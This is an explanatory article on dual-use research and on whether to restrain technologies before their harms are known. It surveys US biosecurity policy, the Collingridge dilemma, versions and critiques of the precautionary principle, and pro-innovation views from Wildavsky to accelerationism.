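# Dual-use science and whether to restrain useful technologies before their harms are known

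## What dual-use science is and why the decision comes early

Dual-use science is research whose results can be used for both good and serious harm. For instance, the techniques that weaken a virus for a live vaccine can also help someone trying to build a weapon. Scientists, funders and governments have to decide which dual-use work to support, supervise or stop, usually before anyone can show what harm, if any, will follow. The problem exists in many fields, but most of the debate is about the life sciences, where laboratories all over the world have the necessary equipment and skills.

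The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes a case from 2001 in which researchers in Australia altered the mousepox virus, creating a highly virulent strain that killed even vaccinated mice, and published their results. Some scientists valued such work for what it taught about infectious disease, while others saw a "roadmap" for terrorists.

### From civilian and military to benefit and harm

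"Dual use" began as a term in arms control and export policy for technology with both civilian and military applications. Nuclear physics was the classic example, since the discovery of fission, announced in 1939, led to both power stations and bombs. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies set up export controls to keep such technology from the Soviet Union. US export rules still use the term this way. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) note in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that those rules cover items with civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, war or weapons of mass destruction.

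Biologists began using the term differently after the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway and the 2001 anthrax letters made terrorism the main worry. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report after its committee's chair, described a "dual use dilemma" in which the same technologies can be used for human betterment and for bioterrorism. In this sense, the term separates beneficial uses from harmful ones, whether the user is civilian or military, so a vaccine developed by a military laboratory counts as a beneficial use.

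The newer meaning has an obvious weakness, which is that almost anything fits it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, a household necessity that also features in a large share of knife crime, and suggest counting a technology as dual-use only if malice or negligence could turn it to large-scale harm. The US government met the same difficulty in biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that it set up in 2005, recognised that nearly all life science could count as dual-use and marked off a narrower class, dual-use research of concern. Under the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), this class took in life-science research that met three conditions:

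- on current understanding, one could reasonably anticipate that it would yield knowledge, products or technologies open to misuse;
- the misuse would need no modification of the results, or only a minor one;
- the misuse would pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment, materiel or national security.

"Reasonably anticipated" meant that experts in the field expected the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood. An experiment fell outside the class if they thought a dangerous result was technically possible but highly unlikely.

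People who had to apply these terms found them unclear. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers complained of undefined terms and expected institutions to interpret the same rules differently. The participants were invited and would have had to do the extra work themselves, so they were hardly neutral. Still, if two laboratories cannot agree on what falls within a class of research, no rule about that class will treat them alike. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has since replaced the 2024 policy. It drops the list of named pathogens and covers "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or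 resist treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society.

### How harm arrives, and what anyone knows beforehand

Research can do harm by accident, through misuse, or as a slow side effect of something used as intended. Accidents are the best documented. Surveys cited by the National Academies found 4,079 laboratory-acquired infections between 1930 and 1978, with 168 deaths, and a later search of the literature found 1,267 more over the following twenty years, with 22 deaths. The United States has no uniform reporting system, so even its recent record is incomplete. The National Academies could name only one serious American incident of misuse, the anthrax mailings of October 2001. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's history of fourteen hazards, includes an example of a slow side effect. Doctors prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol,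 and the damage appeared in their patients' children.

These routes call for different defences. A sealed laboratory guards against accidents but doesn't stop anyone from misusing a published method. Keeping the method secret guards against misuse, though it may also make accidents harder to learn from. Neither measure would have revealed the harm diethylstilboestrol did to the children of women who took it. Some disputes, such as the one over enhanced influenza viruses, involve both accident and misuse.

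The European Environment Agency distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance by how much anyone can know in advance. Expected value makes the difference exact. Suppose that a decision-maker can list every possible outcome *i* of an action, and knows the value *v*ᵢ and the probability *p*ᵢ of each. The expected value of the action is then Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, and the decision-maker can compare it with the expected value of any other action.

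- **Risk** is the condition in which all of these numbers are available. The agency's example is asbestos since 1965, when both the diseases and their likelihood were known.
- **Uncertainty** is the condition in which the outcomes are known but there is no sound basis for the probabilities. Antibiotics in animal feed have been in this position since 1969: scientists knew that the practice might breed drug resistance in people and could not give the odds.
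- **Ignorance** is the condition in which the list of outcomes is itself incomplete, so that the sum leaves out terms nobody has thought of. Before 1974 nobody had suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the inert gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer.

A hazard can pass from one condition to another. The link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer, belonged to ignorance until 1959.

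Misuse of research mostly falls under uncertainty. The National Academies observe that an editor with a sensitive manuscript knows someone might use it to cause harm but can't put a number on how likely that is. Some theorists deny that this is a real obstacle, because on the Bayesian view, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, one can always arrive at a number. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* objects that this stretches the word "uncertainty" to cover cases that are really tractable. Someone who accepts rough subjective odds can weigh a dangerous experiment much as they would any other gamble, but someone who rejects them needs another kind of rule.

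When little research has been done, it is also easy to mistake a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. British officials identified the cattle disease BSE in 1986 and for years reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence of danger. According to the European Environment Agency, nobody ever surveyed how many infected but healthy-looking cattle were entering the food chain. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

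### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out the standard version of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argues that while a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

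Collingridge's example was the motor car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog, the lead in petrol or the dependence on oil. Today everyone can see these effects, but changing how people build and use cars is very hard. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change "entrenchment". Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so altering it means altering them too, and firms and customers acquire a stake in keeping it. Forecasts can add to entrenchment. Energy planners who expect demand to grow build large power plants to be safe, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows, which seems to confirm the forecast.

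Much of the evidence about a technology comes from using it, but using it also entrenches it. Waiting for evidence is therefore a decision to let the work proceed and to respond to any harm later with less effective tools. That may be sensible where the harm would be small or easy to undo.

There is still less time to decide about research. A government can remove lead from petrol even after decades of harm, but nobody can recall a laboratory method that thousands of people have read. The National Research Council's committee noted that by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, conference talks and conversations with colleagues may already have spread much of its content. It therefore wanted review to begin at the earliest stages of the work, which in practice means judging an experiment before it has produced any results.

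Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover and correct quickly and cheaply, a property he called corrigibility, and keeping other options open. Croy objects that following this advice requires the foresight Collingridge rules out. Corrigibility costs money, and a developer who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy thinks developers can predict some effects better than others (those of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars) and should include at least some correctable designs among those they pursue. The objection is a good one for ordinary mistakes but weaker for an organism that could spread without limit, because developers with even a modest ability to predict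 could tell that no later spending would correct the mistake.

Since 1980, regulation of new technologies has succeeded more often than the strict form of the dilemma would allow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes many successes to new technologies often causing harm in ways regulators already understand, such as smoke from combustion. Cases like CFCs were harder because the mechanism of harm had yet to be discovered. Scientific research is unusual because its risks are very poorly understood, yet it can be tightly controlled. Experiments may disturb nature in ways nobody has tried, but public agencies provide much of the funding, researchers form small, close networks, and a temporary halt is feasible. The article therefore classes several past scares over research as possible successes, but acknowledges that the absence of disaster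 may have been luck.

### Two errors and many forms of restraint

A decision made before the evidence is in may restrain something harmless and lose its benefits, or allow something harmful. Demanding more proof of danger before acting makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Standards of proof range from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt", and the European Environment Agency regards the choice among them as political because it determines who bears the consequences of a mistake.

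The agency also holds that the losses from preventive action are easier to see than the harm from inaction. The losses are usually tangible and short-term and fall on identifiable parties, while the harm is vaguer, more widely spread and later. A company knows at once that it has lost a product, but people who will fall ill in thirty years do not yet know it. This difference favours permission. In research, however, it can favour restriction, because nobody can identify the patient who died for lack of a treatment that a forbidden experiment might have led to. The agency accepts that too much precaution reduces innovation and closes lines of inquiry, but a history of well-known hazards cannot show how often that happens. The new American policy has already revived the argument. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports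 warnings from infectious disease experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Restraint itself takes several forms, and most of them stop well short of prohibition.

| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Makes approval depend on a judgement of risks and benefits | Under the 2026 policy of the US Government, an independent body examines borderline experiments, within 90 days where practicable |
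| Refusal of funds | Withdraws public money and leaves private money alone | The same policy denies federal funds to dangerous gain-of-function research, including the creation of mirror organisms (hypothetical life built from molecules of the opposite handedness) |
| Limits on publication | Delays, edits or withholds a result | In 2005 a journal delayed a paper modelling a botulinum attack on the milk supply after a US health official wrote to it, as the National Academies recount |
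| Licence | Requires permission to hold or handle something | US "select agent" rules govern the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins |
| Moratorium | Halts work for a time or until stated conditions are met | The US government froze funding for some gain-of-function studies from 2014 to 2017 |
| Ban | Forbids an activity outright | The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons |

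Each form has gaps. The 2026 policy encourages but does not require institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it does not cover most purely computational design of organisms. Limits on publication depend largely on editors' consent. When the biosecurity board suggested changes to a 2005 paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, *Science* printed the paper without them.

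Restraint can also apply at different stages. The Biological Weapons Convention restricts development but permits research for peaceful or defensive purposes, although the National Research Council warns that the two are hard to tell apart in basic biology. Rules against asbestos or against antibiotics in feed restrict use. Stopping research closes off more ways for harm to arise, but it also gives up benefits that nobody has yet identified. A rule on use can target a specific harm, but it leaves the knowledge in circulation. American thinking has moved toward restraint at the research stage. In 2004 the National Research Council's committee preferred oversight and better communication to prohibiting areas of research, whereas the 2026 policy states that some research should not take place anywhere, under any circumstances.

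There are three positions on when to use these measures. Advocates of precaution hold that a credible threat of serious harm justifies protective action before scientists have established whether the harm is real. Those who would press ahead think people should be free to innovate by default. They argue that lost progress also leads to deaths and that new technology tends to provide solutions to the problems it creates. Advocates of steering want to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing work that adds to the danger and speeding up work that protects against it.

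## The case for precaution

The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, traces it from international initiatives of the 1970s to German environmental policy of the 1980s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. The English term now covers a family of rules under which protective action against a serious threat need not wait for scientific certainty. The rules differ on how serious the threat must be, how much evidence is enough, what action is required, and who bears the burden of proof. Critics often attack a version that few defenders hold, so it helps to begin with the texts.

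### Three texts

More states have accepted Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) than any other version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. However, it doesn't oblige them to act. A government can still argue that the available measures cost too much or that it lacks the means, since states need apply the principle only "according to their capabilities".

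The Wingspread Statement goes much further. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American organisation, gathered 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists at the Wingspread conference centre. Their statement, printed in the network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. The participants complained that under risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, new products got the benefit of the doubt and victims had to prove what had injured them.

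The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a guide for officials, written partly to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. Officials should start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If it gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot settle the size of the risk, they make a political decision about whether to act. They should consider a minority scientific view if its holders are credible. Action can range from funding research or warning the public to a total ban. The measure must not aim for zero risk, and it must be proportionate to the level of protection officials want, consistent with how they treat similar risks, and open to review as the science develops. Officials must also compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, giving public health more weight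 than economic considerations.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection |
| Evidence | Less than full certainty | Cause and effect may be partly unproven | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation |
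| Action | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures | Anything from research to a ban, if proportionate |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent | Decided case by case |

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, because whoever carries it then loses. In *Knowledge kills action*, Holbrook and Briggle compare reversing the burden to treating a technology as guilty until proven innocent. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, European law already requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them, while consumers must show that most other products are dangerous. A drug company can test for safety in trials, but a scientist proposing a new kind of experiment on a pathogen may have no equivalent, because the experiment is itself how people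 would learn what the altered organism does.

### Responsibility to future people

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution its best-known moral argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought earlier ethics dealt mainly with people living near one another at the same time, because human action rarely reached further. Modern technology can alter the conditions of life across the planet and for generations, while the ability to predict its effects lags behind the power to cause them. The people most exposed to those effects do not exist yet, so they cannot consent, complain or offer anything in return. Jonas therefore modelled the duty toward them on a parent's duty to an infant, which does not depend on exchange.

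Hans Jonas argued that when a decision could threaten humanity's survival, a forecast of disaster should count for more than an equally credible forecast of benefit. In his view, people may gamble with their own lives, but nobody has the right to risk everyone's existence to make life better. He allowed that a great risk might be justified to escape an equally great evil.

That exception is important for dual-use research because its defenders often say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Jonas's argument is strongest against a technology that promises only comfort or profit, and less useful when the work it would forbid might save a large part of humanity.

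### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for conditions under which it is rational to let the worst case decide. His rule is a restricted form of maximin, which tells a decision-maker to compare the worst outcome of each option and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since it would sacrifice any gain, however large and likely, to avoid a slightly worse worst case. As Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reports the proposal, Gardiner applies it only when four conditions hold:

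- nothing is known about the probabilities of the possible outcomes;
- the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe;
- the precaution costs very little;
- every alternative to the precaution may end in catastrophe.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Suppose that going ahead with a technology gains 100 if it is harmless and loses 10 if it is harmful, while holding back yields 0 either way. Maximin favours holding back, because 0 is better than −10. A rival rule, minimax regret, is to minimise the largest possible shortfall from the best available result. Holding back could fall short by 100 and going ahead by only 10, so this rule favours going ahead. If the possible gain is instead 1 and the possible loss 1,000, which fits Gardiner's conditions, both rules favour holding back. Such a case therefore gives no guidance about which rule to follow in the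 cases people argue about, where precaution means giving up a large benefit.

The first condition has also attracted criticism. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) argues that precaution is better justified by risk-avoidance, the view that people should give extra weight to bad scenarios even when they know the exact odds. If Buchak is right, the case for precaution could survive a credible probability estimate. For most dual-use research, though, the second and third conditions are harder to meet. Halting an experiment in one country does not guarantee that nobody will do it elsewhere, and giving up a useful line of research usually means losing substantial benefits.

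### Ruin

The mathematician and former trader Nassim Taleb and his colleagues want a stricter principle for a smaller set of cases. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes ordinary harm, which stays local and allows recovery, from ruin, which spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. A gambler who has lost everything can't keep betting, and an extinct species can't recover. They would require proponents of any action with a suspected risk of ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe. They leave all other cases to ordinary risk management, which allows people to weigh harms against benefits.

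The first argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate, and someone who accepts one because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% risk, the chance of survival is 99% after one exposure, about 37% after 100, and below 1% after 500. With a risk of one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues mention, it still falls to about 37% after 10,000 exposures.

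The conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next one, a series starting at a 1% risk would leave about a 98% chance of survival, however long it continued. Laboratories do learn from accidents, but the most informative accident would be a ruinous one, which would also be the last. Taleb and colleagues therefore give little weight to a clean record as evidence that the next exposure is safe.

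Taleb and colleagues' second argument is about the size of the loss. They count harm as the destruction summed over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But the same argument counts against restraint if restraint could also lead to ruin. Suppose that banning a line of research has some tiny chance of leaving humanity defenceless against a natural plague. The expected loss is then infinite on both sides, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Taleb and colleagues reduce this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the ground that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is some evidence about natural plagues, but weaker evidence about plagues in a world connected by air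 travel, which they themselves count among the systems where one event can dominate all the others.

Their argument depends on classifying risks correctly. They leave nuclear power in small quantities to cost-benefit analysis because its accidents are local and well studied, and they do the same for vaccination. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because such plants can spread widely and little is known about the effects, rather than because they have identified a way the crops could lead to ruin. If wide distribution and ignorance are enough, the principle covers far more technologies than they intend. A pathogen engineered to pass easily between people is a clearer example, since a local mistake could become a global one through a known mechanism.

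### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the precautionary principle "in its strongest forms" is incoherent. A rule against any step that creates a risk of harm also forbids regulation, because regulation creates risks too. For example, banning experiments with a dangerous virus might delay a vaccine, but permitting them might release the virus, so the rule forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

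Critics who say strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves often dismiss weak versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, as trivial. They argue that no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. But people make that demand more often than these critics assume, as they did in the British response to BSE. A rule against using missing evidence as an excuse would have changed the argument there, though not necessarily the policy.

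The charge of incoherence needs a better answer, and Steel rejects several that defenders have offered. One is to ignore threats below some fixed standard of evidence, but this fails whenever the side effects of the precaution also meet the standard. Another is that a precaution always concerns one particular danger, so antibiotics before surgery are a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is irrelevant. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave a plausible and serious harm out of the decision. A third answer is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But a regulation is itself an action, so any harm it does would count as harm caused by the government.

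His own solution develops the requirement of proportionality. A version of the principle has to specify a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy, and the same standard must not rule out the remedy. Suppose a government is considering halting experiments on a virus. If its standard is "prevent any possible harm", the standard rules out the halt too, because the halt might do harm. If its standard is "prevent any harm on the scale of a pandemic for which there is a credible mechanism", the government has to ask whether the halt could credibly lead to a pandemic. It might, if these experiments were the only way to develop a vaccine that people will soon need. If safer methods could produce the same vaccine, the standard allows the halt.

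Steel's requirement is an improvement because it turns Sunstein's contradiction into a factual question about what the remedy would do. It does not guarantee an answer, since in some cases every available remedy may fail the test. The decision-maker must then choose a narrower remedy, a different standard or another method.

Taleb and colleagues respond to Sunstein's objection that precaution leads to paralysis by limiting where the principle applies. People who cross a road risk their own lives, but the harm from a mistake does not spread to everyone else, so the principle does not apply. They also prefer stopping the activity that creates a threat to adding something new to the system as a remedy, since the addition may bring dangers of its own. This answers Sunstein only where stopping the activity carries no comparable danger.

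### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued, more formally, that precaution, once stated precisely, contradicts other rules that a rational person should accept. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, restates and strengthens two of Peterson's results.

The first contradiction concerns a crude version of the precautionary principle, on which two options are equally good if they are equally likely to end in some fatal outcome. Suppose that two experiments each have a 2% chance of disaster, but the disaster would probably be a local outbreak in the first and a pandemic in the second. On the crude version, the experiments are equally good, but anyone who thinks a worse disaster should be less likely, other things being equal, will prefer the first. The contradiction is real, but defenders can avoid it by dropping the claim that the two options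 are equally good.

Peterson's second result is more troublesome because it uses a version so weak that, in his view, no advocate of precaution could refuse it. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, and neither chance is negligible, choose the safer option. The following case shows how the conflict arises:

1. A cautious policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe, a 98% chance of a modest benefit and a 1% chance of a great one. A bold policy has a 2% chance of the same catastrophe, a 1% chance of the modest benefit and a 97% chance of the great one.
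2. Suppose that doubling the chance counts as "sufficiently more likely". The precautionary rule then excludes the bold policy.
3. Suppose also that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for an extra risk of catastrophe. For some size of the great benefit, the bold policy must then be acceptable.
4. The same policy is now both acceptable and unacceptable, so one of the two suppositions has to go.

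Boyer (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?*, rejects Peterson's assumptions. Peterson assumes that people can compare the value of any two outcomes, but many decisions about catastrophe involve goods with no common measure. Steel similarly asks how anyone could say, without being arbitrary, which benefit exactly offsets a greater chance of disaster. Stewart shows that neither objection removes the conflict, because his proof requires neither an exact offset nor a general scale of value, only one pair of options in which the riskier is acceptable.

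One option for defenders is to deny that ordinary benefits ever compensate for a non-negligible increase in the risk of catastrophe. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) build this priority into the measure of value, ranking options first by how well they avoid catastrophe and only then by everything else. The resulting rule is consistent, and even a critic, Stefánsson (2024), grants in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that it keeps every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity is roughly the assumption that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking. Without it, a minute increase in the risk of catastrophe would outweigh any number of ordinary lives saved, unless the rule ignores very small probabilities.

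The other choice is to permit trade-offs and apply precaution afterwards. Stewart describes a rule with two stages for people who can give only a range of probabilities. They first discard every option that does not have the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. From those that remain, they choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest. In this invented example, experts agree only that the chance of disaster lies between 1% and 10%:

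| Option | Value if all goes well | Value if disaster strikes | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 10 | −200 | 7.9 | −11 |
| Supervise | 6 | −30 | 5.64 | 2.4 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Permission is best if the chance of disaster is below about 2.3%, and supervision is best in the rest of the range. A halt is never best, so the first stage eliminates it. The second stage selects supervision because its lowest expected value is 2.4, compared with −11 for permission. But if credible experts put the upper limit at 20%, supervision's expected value could be as low as −1.2, and a halt would pass the first stage and be selected at the second. The rule is coherent and cautious, but it shifts much of the dispute to whose estimates belong in the range.

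### Does precaution stifle innovation?

The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* reports critics' complaints that precaution creates legal uncertainty and ignores the benefits lost when progress is prevented. As an illustration, it imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. With modern knowledge of global warming, the regulator might well refuse. Yet steam power also led to an enormous rise in living standards, and nobody in the early 1800s could have predicted either result. The OECD concludes that the regulator should not have been limited to approval or prohibition, and could have begun with small trials, then authorised wider use subject to periodic reviews. This is sensible, but a review in 1850 would hardly have detected the warming, and whole economies ran on fossil fuels by the time the evidence was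 clear.

Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, thinks critics misunderstand both precaution and innovation. In his view, the precautionary principle is a reason to inquire more widely when the numbers needed for risk assessment are missing, and was never meant to be a complete decision rule. The inquiry should be independent of the interests involved and look for gaps in knowledge. It should compare a technology with its alternatives, examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks, and apply the same scrutiny to doing nothing. It may lead to a licence or a monitoring scheme instead of a ban.

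Stirling adds that technologies develop along branching paths, so holding back one branch helps another. Restrictions on nuclear power favour renewable energy, for example, and restrictions on modified crops favour other methods of breeding. He describes precaution as "steering, not stopping, innovation". His argument establishes that restraint need not reduce total innovation, but not that the favoured branch will be as good as the one held back. Researchers can measure how the branches compare by studying the nuclear shutdowns in Germany and Japan and the EU's rules on modified crops.

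Stirling's broader inquiry also takes time, and a long enough review can stop a project as effectively as a ban. He concedes that governments sometimes apply precaution selectively, to technologies they already dislike, and calls this illegitimate. The OECD suspects that this has happened in energy policy, where public perception and politics have sometimes counted for more than evaluation. A rule that requires equal scrutiny of every option gives critics grounds to object when a government is selective, though the government can still ignore them.

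### Which versions survive

Rio's version of the precautionary principle is defensible because it rules out only the argument that nobody should act before the proof is complete, and leaves open what to do next. The Wingspread Statement fails if officials read its central sentence as a complete decision rule, since almost every policy raises some threat of harm. However, the statement also calls for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". Its rule becomes usable with a higher threshold of harm and Steel's test of the remedy.

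The European Commission's version is a workable procedure, but two governments could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions, because each chooses its own level of protection. Stirling's version has the same limit. A wider inquiry may reveal a safer route to the same benefit, which makes the decision easy. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much benefit to give up for how much safety. In such cases, restraint has an extra advantage when it keeps a choice open until more is known. Economists call this advantage option value.

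Demanding near-certainty about safety is defensible only when the harm could spread uncontrollably and could not be reversed, and when holding back would not be comparably dangerous. Most dual-use research does not meet these conditions, because its accidents would be local or its misuse limited in scale. An experiment that could produce an uncontrollable, self-spreading organism might meet them, if people could get any protection it promised in a safer way.

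## The case for pressing ahead

People who want to press ahead with new technology usually accept that it can be dangerous. They argue that societies become safer by using technologies, finding their faults and fixing them, and that restrictions interrupt this process. They therefore think governments should have to justify restrictions, rather than innovators having to justify their work. Many would still restrict the most dangerous work, but some think that slowing technology amounts to killing people.

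### Wildavsky's theory of safety

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer. He had set out the central idea in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* written just after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. He argued that people learn by making mistakes, even though the accident seemed to show that nobody had tried hard enough to remove the risk. First models are seldom reliable, and later ones improve because engineers have seen the earlier ones fail. If governments allow only trials that are guaranteed to succeed, there will be fewer trials and more errors will go uncorrected.

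Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. In an article for the online library Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation is demanding because officials have to know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience depends on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, which people can use against dangers nobody predicted. Using these resources to guard against a hazard that never occurs leaves fewer for responding to other hazards.

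*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reports that Wildavsky preferred to act against a danger in advance only when people could predict it well and knew what to do about it. He also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. When one design fails, for example, engineers can switch to another. This works only if the failures are independent, and a contagious pathogen would break that condition because one laboratory's mistake could harm everyone.

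### What More asks of a regulator

The philosopher Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, proposed a direct alternative to the precautionary principle in 2004. His proactionary principle makes the freedom to innovate the default and requires regulators to count the costs of restriction. A revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), describes the procedure more fully. A regulator considering a halt to experiments on a virus would proceed roughly as follows:

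1. Require those who want the halt to prove their case.
2. Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose if the research stopped.
3. Judge the risk of a laboratory outbreak by the same standard as the risk of a natural one.
4. Consider restrictions only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable, and count it for less if people could adapt to it.
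5. Keep any restriction in proportion to the likely harm, and set a trigger for reconsidering it later.

The regulator must also hear from everyone the decision could affect. Much of this resembles the European Commission's guidance on precaution. The two differ mainly when the evidence is inconclusive, where the Commission allows officials to act on reasonable grounds for concern and More leaves innovators free to continue.

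More's fourth step has a flaw that matters for dual-use research. Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people, while another has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 for the first and 100 for the second. A regulator who takes "significant probability" to mean at least 1% would consider restricting only the second. But More also tells regulators to favour measures with the highest expected value, which here would favour restricting the first. The principle would be more consistent if regulators judged probability and severity together.

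### Permission as a default, risk as a duty

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation". In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he says that governments should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a "compelling case" that they will cause serious harm. He would deal with most problems afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. One of his reasons is that rules written in advance go out of date. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its federal regulations. The figure doesn't show how many of those rules needed updating, and some, such as a ban on a poison, may work well for fifty years without changes.

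Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, treats risk-taking as part of what makes people human. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, he describes a view that the capacity for progress defines humanity and that restricting risk-taking puts humanity in greater danger. He wants advocates to present this outlook as courage in the face of uncertainty rather than promise convenience. In the institute's interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he also entertains the idea that citizens have a "duty" to be active in science.

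Fuller accepts that people will suffer harm along the way and thinks society should concentrate on compensating them. He openly compares belief in progress to a pyramid scheme, in which each person's success depends on recruiting others, and says that a similar psychology lay behind the global financial crisis. This comparison is a reason to doubt his conclusion, because a shared belief that risks will prove worth taking can keep people investing in a project long after they should have stopped.

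### Accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for faster technological development, especially of AI, that spread online among technologists from 2022. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) puts two of the movement's pseudonymous writers at the top of a list of "patron saints" and defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Thierer wants governments to stop obstructing new technology, while Andreessen also wants people to speed up its development.

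He bases his case on growth, arguing that technology is the only source of growth that never runs out, that advances make further advances easier, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the economic value they create, with the rest going to society. This is a good reason to think that private profit understates the benefits of innovation. But harms also fall on outsiders, and the estimate doesn't measure them.

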